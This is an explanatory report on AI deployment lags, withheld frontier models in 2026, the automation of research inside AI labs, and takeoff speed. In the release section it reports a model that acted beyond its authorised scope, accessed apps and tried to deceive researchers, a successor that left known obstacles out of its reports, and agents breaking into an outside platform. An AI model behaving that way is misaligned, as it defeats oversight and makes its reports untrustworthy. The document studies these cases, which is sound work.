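*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looked for the pattern in Census data on tens of thousands of US manufacturing businesses. It covered industrial technologies such as machine vision, not today's AI agents. Factories that scored one standard deviation higher on an index of AI use had productivity 1.33 percentage points lower. Factories that expect to benefit are more likely to adopt AI, which can hide part of the loss. After correcting for this, the paper estimated a short-run loss of about 60 percentage points.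 The correction relied on whether factories reported a shortage of AI skills, so the estimate applies only to factories whose adoption depended on having those skills and should not be taken as the usual loss.

Firms that already used AI by 2017 had faster growth in revenue, employment and labour productivity up to 2021. This comparison includes only firms that survived, so it overstates what an early adopter could expect on average. Older businesses had larger short-run losses. About a third of the loss at older factories came from dropping established management practices, such as tracking production targets.

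Economists often compare such delays with the electrification of factories. Many early factories replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the same shafts and belts. The larger gains came after owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor. A telephone company that lets AI write its code but keeps every old approval step resembles those early factories.

If the comparison with electrification is sound, older organisations should gain less from AI at first. This fits the evidence that older factories suffered larger losses and that developers gained less from AI in old code. But electrification is a poor guide to how long the delay will last. Factory owners had to replace buildings and machinery that could last for decades, whereas the software company doubled its pull requests per developer in ten months without building anything. AI systems may also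 help with their own integration. However, their work may still need to be checked by experts such as senior accountants, which was not true of an electric motor once it ran properly.

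## Why might developers delay releasing their most capable systems?

Developers usually say they hold back their strongest systems because outsiders might misuse them or because the systems don't reliably stay within their instructions. They may also be short of computing power, want to keep a useful research tool to themselves, or fear that rivals will copy the system. But developers can't earn money from a model that nobody can buy, and a rival may soon sell one just as good. In the 2026 cases with known dates, the wait for a wider release ranged from about two weeks to three and a half months, although one OpenAI model was never released.

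Developers have delayed releases before. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later, in March 2023. In 2026, developers also gave selected outsiders early access, or sold versions with some functions removed. All dates in the table are from 2026. "By" marks the earliest public evidence of use, which may have begun sooner.

| Model | First known internal or restricted use | Wider release | Developer's stated reason |
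|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February (Anthropic's staff); 7 April (selected partners) | None; Claude Fable 5, a later model of the same class, on 9 June | It could find and exploit unknown security flaws |
| GPT-6 Astra | By 7 August (inside OpenAI) | From 3 September, without advanced cyber functions | Critical level of cyber ability |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | By September (internal tests) | None; GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November | It did not stay within its authorised scope well enough |
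| OpenAI's mathematics model | By September | Still unreleased on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 of its manuscripts | Unclear |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September (vetted cybersecurity partners) | 13 October | A head start for defenders |

### Misuse and unreliable behaviour

Anthropic's tests showed that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws in major operating systems and web browsers that their makers did not know about. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company kept the model off general sale largely because of these abilities. It gave access only to organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity. The same skill helps attackers and defenders, so early access gives defenders time to repair flaws before attackers have an equally good tool. Google DeepMind, in *Fairwind Program*, gave the same reason for offering its models first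 to governments, healthcare providers, telecommunications services and similar partners.

Anthropic noted that its safety policy did not require it to withhold the model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a more explicit rule. The company does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous ability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development, whatever its release plans. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can build working attacks on unknown flaws in many well-defended systems with no human involved, or carry out a new attack from start to finish given only a general goal.

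OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical on 1 September and began releasing it two days later, in a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. So a Critical rating doesn't have to delay a release for long if the safeguards are ready. OpenAI's leaders can also reject the recommendations of the internal group that oversees the framework, so outsiders can't predict a release date from the rules alone.

OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was supposed to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, summarised a Wall Street Journal report that the model had acted beyond the scope of its tasks and tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI described the problem more mildly in a statement quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*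 (2026), saying the model fell short at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what work it had done.

This kind of fault matters most for long tasks. Suppose a model exceeds its authority at random, on average once in every 10,000 actions. The chance that it does so at least once is 0.1% in a request that takes ten actions and 63% in a project that takes 10,000. A developer could reasonably sell such a model for short requests but refuse to let customers run it unsupervised on a project for weeks.

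Unreliable behaviour can also delay a developer's own use of a model, while the risk that outsiders will misuse a model gives the developer little reason to keep it from staff. Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether Mythos Preview might damage internal systems before letting its staff use it widely. It had not done this for any earlier model. OpenAI became stricter after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before employees use it for practical work, and another before release. OpenAI acknowledged that its new requirements slow releases.

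It is hard to tell how firm OpenAI's standard for release is. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the AI blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended, but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how it reported on its work. GPT-6.2 Astra's fault may be much milder than GPT-6.1 Astra's, but outsiders would need to see both models' results on the same tests to know whether the model had improved or OpenAI had relaxed its standard.

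### Computing power, research and copying

A chip that is answering customers' requests can't also train the next model or run researchers' experiments. Anthropic's terms for Fable 5 suggest capacity was tight. According to maxrave.dev's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5, bringing a Mythos-class model to general use*, some subscriptions included the model only until 22 June, after which users might have to buy credits unless Anthropic had enough capacity to extend the offer. Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026) reported that Anthropic then planned to require credits from 8 July, but postponed this to 12 July after complaints. A chip shortage might also have made it easier for Anthropic to limit Mythos Preview to a few partners, but the company did not give that as a reason.

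A developer might also withhold a model, or only its help with AI research, to stay ahead in that research, as in Kokotajlo's thought experiment. None of the developers in the table is known to have given this reason, though a company with this motive would gain little by admitting it. The restrictions on released models provide some evidence against it. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Fable 5 passes certain requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 if they concern cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or copying the model, a list that does not include AI research.

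OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra even though it rated the model High for "AI Self-Improvement", its category for models that could speed up AI development. OpenAI described it as the first model with this rating that it had deployed externally, which leaves open whether its staff were already using another model with the same rating.

The copying developers fear is mostly *distillation*, which means training a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers. Withholding a model is the surest protection, because outsiders can't collect answers from a model they can't use. Even so, developers have mostly tried to protect models they sell. Anthropic diverts requests that look like distillation to Opus 4.8, and OpenAI strengthened its protections with GPT-6.2 Astra.

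### Reasons to release early

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months after giving up on GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg reported that the release came days before Anthropic's stock-market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. A company raising money has an obvious reason to show its best product, though the timing doesn't prove that investors hurried the release. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California had sued OpenAI that month, alleging a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, a claim no court has tested yet.

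Developers lose more by waiting when they have rivals. Suppose a developer could release a model in January, and a competitor will release an equally good one in April. If the developer waits until April, it gives up three months of having the best product on the market. If it waits until July, it also loses customers to the competitor, and some will not come back. Google opened Gemini 4 Argon to developers and businesses 13 days after announcing it for selected partners (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). It charged half the eventual price until the end of November, which suggests it wanted customers to switch.

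Developers also learn from users, because testers inside a company can't think of everything that millions of people will ask. Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5's filters strict enough at first to catch some harmless scientific and security requests, and expected to relax them as testing continued after the launch.

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the less restricted version of the same model. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it understood the government had learned of a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored access on 1 July, a day after the government lifted the controls, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The order also covered Anthropic's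 foreign employees, so unlike most release delays, this one limited work inside the company too.

### Withheld, restricted or too expensive

When a developer withholds a model completely, only its own staff can use it to automate work. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* describes a model that Google was already using on its Chrome and Android code in July, when only governments and trusted partners had outside access. The Chrome team also used Gemini 4 Argon to separate the code that handles web pages from a folder of about 6 million lines, and finished months of work in weeks, according to Newsroom America's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026). Google reported this on the day of the general release, so at least part of the work took place before most customers could buy the model. The report doesn't show how much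 of the work the engineers did themselves.

Partners with early access to a system can use it only for the work that the terms allow. A telephone company in Anthropic's programme could have used Mythos Preview to look for security flaws in its billing program, but not to write a new billing program.

Removing some functions from a model before release delays only the jobs that need them. The telephone company could have Fable 5 rebuild its billing program in June, but if its security staff asked for a simulated attack on the company's network, Opus 4.8 would probably handle the request. Anthropic kept this division when it updated the models. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported on 1 September that anyone could use Fable 5.1, while Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences. At organizations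 that aren't partners, security work and parts of biology may therefore stay unautomated for longer than ordinary programming, even if the underlying model is equally good at both.

A third obstacle is price. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Fable 5 cost $10 per million tokens (chunks of text) read and $50 per million written, twice the price of Anthropic's Opus models. Suppose an agent reads 100 million tokens and writes 5 million during a long project. Without discounts for text it has read before, the run would cost $1,250. Few people would pay that for a hobby project, but it is far less than the $50,000 that a three-month project costs the telephone company in the earlier example. If the AI succeeded half the time and checking its work cost $5,000, the company would save money on average as long as each attempt cost less than $20,000. At a 20% success rate, the limit would be $5,000. High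 prices therefore mostly delay cheap tasks, personal projects, and work that needs many attempts.

This obstacle can shrink quickly. By late October, less than two months after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI was selling a smaller model, GPT-6.1 Terra, at $1 and $5 per million tokens. The same run would cost $125 with Terra. OpenAI claimed that Terra matched GPT-6 Astra on one test of professional tasks, but recommended the larger model for the hardest programming work.

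### How long can a developer stay ahead?

Withholding a model gives a developer only a short advantage if others soon build an equally good one. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed models by about four months. If time horizons double every four months, the best open model can handle tasks about half as long as the best closed model can. Withholding a model could also keep a dangerous ability out of general circulation for roughly four months, if an open model then offers that ability without effective safeguards.

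But Epoch's estimate can't include models that outsiders can't use. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview 105 days before Fable 5's release. If an open model matched Fable 5 four months after that release, it would arrive about seven and a half months after Anthropic's staff first had a model of that class. By then, at the same doubling time, the best in-house system would have a time horizon three to four times as long as Mythos Preview's. This calculation may slightly overstate Anthropic's lead, because an open model might match Mythos Preview sooner than the newer Fable 5.

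Closed developers' lead may also be longer on some kinds of work than on others. Benchmarks tend to use tasks that are easy to mark, and developers can tune models for these tests, so an open model might match a closed one on benchmarks and still do worse at planning a project that takes months. Even a model of equal ability would be less useful to someone with the chips to run ten copies than to a company that can run thousands. If open developers catch up partly through distillation, closed developers could lengthen their lead by releasing less.

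Charlotte Stix and colleagues argued in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that a company could get far ahead without the public noticing. A developer can use its best system to do research that helps build a better one, then repeat the process. Outsiders, meanwhile, judge its progress by the products on sale. Many safeguards and forms of outside scrutiny apply only when a product is released, so they would not reveal this progress in time.

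The 2026 cases partly support both this argument and the view that competition keeps the gap short. OpenAI's mathematics model shows that a developer can have an impressive system that nobody outside the company can test, although OpenAI chose to publish the results. The public learned of Mythos Preview's abilities six weeks after Anthropic's staff began using it, and could buy a similar model nine weeks after that. Google's customers waited two weeks for Argon. These short delays fit the view that competition speeds up releases, but the table would not include a model that a company had kept secret for a year. Competition might also weaken. Bloomberg noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic had said it would make sense to pace development. If the leading companies slowed their releases together, each would lose fewer customers by waiting.

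Outside assessors might make hidden progress easier to see. On 16 November, OpenAI announced that staff from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company, and ITPro reported that Apollo Research would have access to some unreleased models. Critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) thought the access was too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to more people and that it expected the arrangement to deepen. The assignments ITPro describes concern whether models behave as intended and whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch them if they didn't, but don't include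 measuring how far OpenAI's in-house models are ahead of the ones it sells.

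## How much of their own research have AI companies automated?

By the summer of 2026, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code and leading about a quarter of its AI research work, but people still supervised that work and chose what to study. AI has probably sped up research at the leading companies, though there is no good public evidence that it has doubled the pace of progress for any sustained period.

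### Why AI companies might go first

In the 2023 dialogue that Habryka published, Daniel Kokotajlo predicted that AI companies would use AI engineers "much sooner than the general economy". He thought they could skip making a consumer product and leave much of the remaining tedious work to the AI. AI companies have other advantages over a telephone company. Their staff know the models' weaknesses, and their managers can change how research is done without asking customers or auditors.

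Kokotajlo thought that OpenAI could make progress in algorithms about ten times as fast if it had AI engineers that could think ten times as fast as people. They would not get the company its chips any sooner. Ajeya Cotra agreed that AI companies would adopt AI first, but she doubted that a system which seemed to do an engineer's work would bring a tenfold gain straight away. She expected the large gains to come after people had fitted it into their work and then rebuilt their routines around it.

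Almost everyone at OpenAI was using Codex when fewer than a fifth of its business users were. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its median researcher made only modest use of coding agents at the start of 2026. By mid-August the median researcher used over $600 worth of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest-using tenth each used more than $7,000 worth. The agents' total running time overtook the researchers' working time only in the summer, and by mid-August it was 3.1 times as long. Heavy use therefore took months to spread even among people who build the agents, although better models must explain part of the rise.

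The companies have also had to change their routines, as Cotra expected. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, engineers began producing code faster than their colleagues could review it. Claude now checks every proposed change before it is added to the codebase. Anthropic estimates that such checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. At OpenAI, several teams held sessions where researchers could get help with broken experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

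### What the companies have measured

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published measures of automation. They cover different things, and the companies did the rating themselves.

| Measure | Result | What counts | Who rated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's code written by Claude | Over 80% in May 2026 | Lines of code merged into production | Anthropic's tracking software |
| Anthropic's AI research work that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February, 26% in August | Claude does most of a task from a general instruction, and a person supervises | Anthropic's own models |
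| OpenAI's "research intern" | Reached by September 2026 | Well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days | OpenAI |
| Human help in OpenAI's successful 4–8 hour tasks | Needed in over half | At least one human intervention | An AI classifier at OpenAI |

Claude's share of the code was in the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative, because its software misses some of Claude's code and the rest includes code that other programs generated. The growth in engineers' output also suggests that the figure is conservative. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that, the other 20% would still be 1.6 times the engineer's entire output in 2024, and engineers are unlikely to be typing that much more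 than before.

The 26% figure comes from an index Anthropic introduced in September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, which listed more than sixty tasks in AI research and rated how far AI had automated each, from 0 to 5. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction, as Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*. At level 4, it leads the task, and at level 5, no human is involved. More than 90% of Anthropic's AI research work had reached at least level 3 by August, but Claude was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

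The jump from under 1% to 26% in six months may exaggerate the change. A task counts towards the 26% only when it reaches level 4. If Claude needed slightly too much direction on many tasks in February and slightly less in August, the share would rise sharply even though researchers saved little extra time. Anthropic also used its own models to judge its work, and the published figure doesn't show how often a human expert would have agreed with them.

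OpenAI claims to have an automated research intern, but the definition covers only well-defined tasks under human direction, which is less than the name may suggest. To see how often agents succeed, OpenAI had an AI classifier examine its researchers' sessions and estimate how long each task would take a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to step in at least once. That figure doesn't distinguish between a one-line reminder and an entirely new approach.

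OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine. The classifier can determine whether a program runs, but often not whether an explanation of a strange experimental result is correct. The success rates therefore probably overrepresent work that is easy to check.

None of these measures counts multi-month tasks. In Anthropic's most striking example, Claude made over 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of errors to a thousandth of its former rate. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. That is about ten hours per fix at 2,000 working hours a year, so the project may have been closer to 800 separate tasks of about a day each than to one four-year task.

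### Why a share is not a speed-up

In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Bloomberg's Ghaffary called the 26% figure the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But the figure only measures how much of the work Claude does, so it doesn't show how fast the work is going.

Suppose a group of researchers spends 26% of its time on tasks that AI then takes over completely. If those tasks now take the researchers no time and everything else takes as long as before, a project that needed 100 days needs 74. Work goes 1/0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. More generally, if AI makes a fraction *f* of the work *k* times as fast, the speed-up is

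S = 1 / (1 − f + f/k)

This is *Amdahl's law*, from computing. The speed-up can't exceed 1/(1 − *f*), however large *k* becomes, because the rest of the work still takes as long as before.

The real speed-up at Anthropic could be higher or lower than 1.35, because 26% is not a share of researchers' time. Claude may lead many tasks that were already quick, or a few that used to take weeks. People still spend time supervising the tasks Claude leads, and they also save time on tasks where it only helps. Some of the work might never have been done without AI, so doing it with AI saved no time. The table uses invented values for its other assumptions to show how much the estimated speed-up can vary even if 26% *were* the share of time.

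| Assumption | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| The 26% now takes no time, and the rest takes as long as before | 1.35 |
| The 26% takes a fifth of its old time, because people supervise it | 1.26 |
| Another 64%, where AI helps, also falls to two-thirds of its old time | 1.73 |
| On top of all this, half of each project used to be spent waiting for experiments, and still takes as long | 1.27 |

Claude's share of the code is an even poorer guide. Suppose an engineer used to spend 30% of the day writing code. If Claude now writes 80% of that code, and this saves 80% of the time spent on it, the engineer's work goes 1.32 times as fast. But if the engineer still writes 100 lines a day and Claude adds 400 that nobody would otherwise have written, Claude's share is also 80% and the engineer has saved no time. The extra code may be worth having. Anthropic says staff now build exploratory tools and do clean-up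 work that they would otherwise have put off.

In March 2026, Anthropic also asked 130 employees in its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced without any AI. The median estimate was about four times as much. For a fourfold gain, Amdahl's law implies that AI would have to remove at least three-quarters of the time their work takes. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, and that the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the productivity gain too.

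Readers have good reason to discount such estimates. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research, which had relied on another staff survey. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. It also thought the report had overlooked the important possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating all of it.

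### Has the pace of progress changed?

A company could judge how much AI helps by its pace of progress instead of its researchers' work. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported no sustained doubling of that pace. This is evidence against the view that a fourfold gain in researchers' output had produced fourfold progress, but it is compatible with every speed-up in the table above.

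According to the Indian Express report mentioned earlier, METR found that Anthropic's benchmark scores have grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, which points to a larger change. That is still short of a doubling, so it doesn't contradict the system card. It also doesn't show that AI caused the acceleration, because scores also rise faster if a company buys more chips, hires more people or spends more on training. If those account for part of the acceleration, AI's own contribution is smaller.

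METR, an outside group with access to Anthropic's private data, took the possibility of rapid automation more seriously than the company did. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

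OpenAI's success rates on its researchers' tasks may understate how much the agents have improved, because researchers choose what to hand over and are likely to try harder tasks as the agents get better. For example, if researchers gave agents only routine two-hour repairs in January but also two-hour investigations with no obvious starting point in July, the success rate on two-hour tasks could stay flat even if the agents had improved a lot.

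### Research that is easy to check and research that isn't

AI's strongest results come from research with a clear score. Anthropic gives each model it releases a program that trains a small AI system, and asks the model to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude can change a line, run the program, time it and try again, as Greenblatt's agents did on their software projects. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic warns that the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the original program was, so the result doesn't mean that real training will become 52 times as fast.

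In a more open-ended experiment that could still be scored, Anthropic had a group of Claude agents study how well a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents, which proposed and ran their own experiments, closed 97% after a combined 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of computing.

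However, people had chosen the question and decided how to score the answers, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to the large models Anthropic sells. Experiments on small models are cheap enough to repeat many times, but checking whether a result holds for a large model may take a costly training run, which makes it much harder to find and fix mistakes by trial and error.

Without a score, researchers have to judge for themselves what to try next. Anthropic has tried to measure how well Claude makes such judgements, using 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. It showed various Claude models the session up to that point and asked each what to do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. This judge preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time and Mythos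 Preview's 64% of the time.

Anthropic deliberately chose moments when its researchers had done badly, so these figures don't show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than they do. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If every moment in a session were either a wrong turn or a strong choice, over two-thirds would have to be wrong turns for the judge to prefer Mythos Preview's suggestions more than half the time. But the rise from 51% to 64% in about five months suggests that the models are improving. Researchers could already benefit from asking them for a second opinion when a session seems to be going badly.

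Anthropic argues that poor judgement may not hold AI back much. It thinks most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, while fundamentally new ideas arrive years apart. If people need to supply only a small part of the work, each person can direct far more of it. This is plausible for engineering, but it assumes people can choose between projects as fast as AI can propose them. Anthropic itself reports that its staff now have far more ideas and tools than they can pursue.

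Scarce chips make it even more important to choose the right experiments. Suppose a company has enough chips to run 100 experiments a week, and its researchers used to propose 100. With AI they can propose and program 1,000, but the company can still run only 100. The extra 900 proposals help only if someone can tell which of the 1,000 are most worth running.

In August, new security rules at OpenAI restricted work on GPT-6 Astra, and in the following week the number of chips assigned to experiments with models of that class fell by 59%. Researchers moved about 85% of the freed chips to other models. They evidently had other experiments waiting, which suggests that chips are scarce. OpenAI also reports that the number of experiments per researcher reached a record that month, but its supply of chips had grown considerably since 2025, so the increase can't all be due to AI agents.

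### Better measures

Most published figures describe what AI does, and few show what difference it makes. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics to fill this and other gaps. Some come from experiments and staff surveys, and others from company records of work, staff and spending. The proposal also covers *oversight*, meaning how well people understand and control the research. A company that doubles its pace by no longer checking AI's work has automated more, but may not notice when the work goes wrong.

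Any single metric can be misleading, so the table lists six of the most useful for judging how far automation has gone.

| Metric | What it could show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| How researchers spend their time, recorded by software | Whether directing and checking AI has replaced doing the work | A shorter review may take more mental effort |
| Computing power needed to reach a fixed test score | How fast AI is progressing | Better data or larger training runs may explain the gain |
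| Share of AI research spending that goes on computing | Whether machines are replacing labour | It also rises when chips become more expensive |
| Number of AI researchers | Whether fewer people can do the same research | Companies may hire more people while the remaining human work is still essential |
| Defects in AI's work, sorted by how closely people checked it | Whether faster work is still sound | Existing checks may miss AI's mistakes more often than people's |
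| AI's part in major decisions, such as starting a large training run | Whether companies are handing over judgement as well as labour | Researchers may play down AI's role |

Records of researchers' time would help most with the speed-up calculation. If a company knew that its researchers spent 30% of their time on a group of tasks in 2024 and 5% in 2026 for the same amount of finished work, it would no longer have to guess at *f* and *k*. It could then compare the calculated speed-up with its actual progress. If researchers finished projects twice as fast but the computing power needed for a given score fell no faster than before, something else, such as a shortage of chips, would be holding progress back.

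OpenAI's data on its agents show why it helps to combine metrics. High-level planning makes up only a tiny share of the text the agents produce, but a decision to abandon a research project can fit in a sentence, while the code for one experiment may run to thousands of lines. Tracking who made such decisions would therefore be more informative than measuring the amount of text.

Chan and colleagues also want companies to compare safety research with research that makes models more capable. Safety research may be harder to speed up because safety is harder to measure, especially if a model hides its misbehaviour. Anthropic has begun to publish the share of its research computing power that goes to safety. Raj reports that in a sample week in July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research, and about 12% of what it used for research driven by AI.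 Neither figure shows whether safety research is keeping up, since some of it needs a lot of thought and little computing.

Companies have a commercial reason to keep many of these numbers private. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could collect the most sensitive ones confidentially, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Outside assessors can also examine private data, as METR did for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. Much of this evidence was open to several interpretations, and METR reported that researchers at both organisations were still very uncertain about what it meant.

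## Does slow deployment make AI takeoff slower or more sudden?

Slow deployment can make the economic takeoff slower if the deployment lag grows as AI systems improve, or more sudden if the lag shrinks. A constant lag only postpones the effects. Research inside AI companies has a separate, much shorter lag, so it can speed up while the rest of the economy shows little change.

### A model of the lag

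Let *C*(*s*) be the ability of the best AI systems at time *s*, and *L*(*s*) the deployment lag for systems of that date. An ability that systems reach at time *s* comes into routine use at

t = s + L(s)

If *s* moves forward by one month, *t* moves forward by 1 + *L*′ months, where *L*′ is the change in the lag per month. Ability in use therefore grows at the rate

C′(s) / (1 + L′(s))

Suppose ability improves steadily and today's systems take 30 months to come into use. If the lag stays at 30 months, its rate of change, *L*′, is zero, and use follows the same path as ability, 30 months later. If each year's systems take six months longer to deploy than the previous year's, *L*′ is 0.5 and use grows two-thirds as fast as ability. If each year's systems take six months less than the previous year's, *L*′ is −0.5 and use grows twice as fast as ability.

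When *L*′ falls below −1, later systems come into use before earlier ones, and the formula no longer gives a sensible growth rate. Suppose system A could run a telephone company's billing at month 0 but needs 30 months of integration. A better system, B, appears at month 18 and needs only 6 months of integration. B is in use at month 24, six months before A would be, so the company abandons A and its billing goes straight from no AI to B.

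The lag between AI's ability and its use can't fall below zero, though it has no similar upper limit. Use can therefore grow faster than ability only for a while. If a 30-month lag disappears, the economy catches up on 30 months of progress, and after that, use can grow only as fast as ability does.

Lags also differ between firms. If firms take between 6 and 30 months to integrate B, distributed evenly across that range, the share using it routinely rises steadily from month 24 to month 48. The change is sudden at each firm, but national statistics show a two-year climb.

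### Could the economic effects come all at once?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, gave the best-known argument for a jump in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected firms to need a lot of work to use the AI systems of the next few years, because they would have to change their workflows and build infrastructure. A later system would work like a remote employee, joining the company, reading documents, messaging colleagues and taking on projects that last weeks. He thought it plausible that firms would still be integrating the earlier systems when this one arrived, so the economic value of AI would rise somewhat abruptly.

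He called this a "sonic boom", and the comparison fits the model closely. The sound of a plane reaches a listener after a delay, which shrinks as the plane approaches. At the speed of sound, the delay shrinks by one second every second, so *L*′ is −1, and the sound from many different moments arrives together.

The argument holds only if the earlier systems take a long time to integrate and the remote worker arrives before firms have finished doing so. Some do take a long time, since the major bank mentioned earlier said its AI projects took several years. Faster AI progress makes the second condition more likely to be met. B overtakes A only if its integration is shorter by more than the 18 months between them. If B had appeared at month 6, a saving of just over six months would have been enough.

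The weakest premise is that the remote worker will be easy to integrate. Aschenbrenner compared GPT-4 to a clever new employee who arrived five minutes ago and has not yet read anything or met anyone. He thought developers could solve this "onboarding problem", perhaps by letting a model read very large amounts of company material at once. That would supply much of the missing context but would not settle who may approve the system's work or who is liable for its mistakes.

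Many programmers already use Claude Code and Codex heavily, even though these tools fall well short of a remote employee who can take over any project. Part of the gain from AI in programming has therefore already happened, which leaves less for a later jump. A larger jump is possible in work where firms have hardly begun to use AI.

Firms' expectations could make the jump larger. A telephone company that believes B is 18 months away may decide not to integrate A at all, because waiting can be more profitable. If most firms do the same, A will have little effect on the economy however good it is, and B will have more to change when it arrives.

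### Can AI do its own integration?

For B to need only 6 months, most of A's 30 months must have been spent on work that a better system can do or make unnecessary. The table breaks the telephone company's integration into consecutive steps, using invented figures.

| Part of the work | What it depends on | Months with A | Months with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting records, converting data, writing tests | Software work | 12 | 1 |
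| Recording what the clerks know | Searching files and talking to people | 5 | 2 |
| Security, legal and audit approval | Permission | 5 | 4 |
| Running the old and new programs side by side | Trust | 3 | 3 |
| Changing jobs and retraining staff | Agreement within the company | 5 | 3 |
| Total | | 30 | 13 |

B does the software work in a twelfth of the time but still comes into use at month 31, one month after A. It cuts the integration by 17 months, but would have to cut it by more than 18 to come into use before A. Kokotajlo's suggestion that AI could automate much of the slow work therefore holds best for the first row.

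A better system can shorten the other delays only a little. It can write the security report and answer the auditors' questions overnight, but the auditors still have to decide, and the three-month trial still takes three months. Other jobs depend on physical changes. An AI system could plan the replacement of a telephone exchange and order the parts, but technicians would have to install them.

Work on A can also speed up B's deployment. By month 18 the company has finished recording what its clerks know. If B can use those records, it takes 11 months to deploy instead of 13 and comes into use at month 29, just ahead of A. How suddenly automation arrives can therefore depend on whether firms prepared for the earlier system, even if they never finish installing it.

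Once AI has taken over the software work of integration, the lag between ability and use no longer shrinks quickly. Steps that need permission and trust set a minimum lag, and from then on use grows about as fast as ability. AI's help with integration may therefore make the economic takeoff steeper for only a short time.

### Why change might stay gradual

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the main case for gradual change in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They separate four stages. *Invention* produces new AI methods, and *innovation* turns them into products. *Adoption* is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. *Diffusion* is the wider spread of use, which may require firms, laws and social norms to change.

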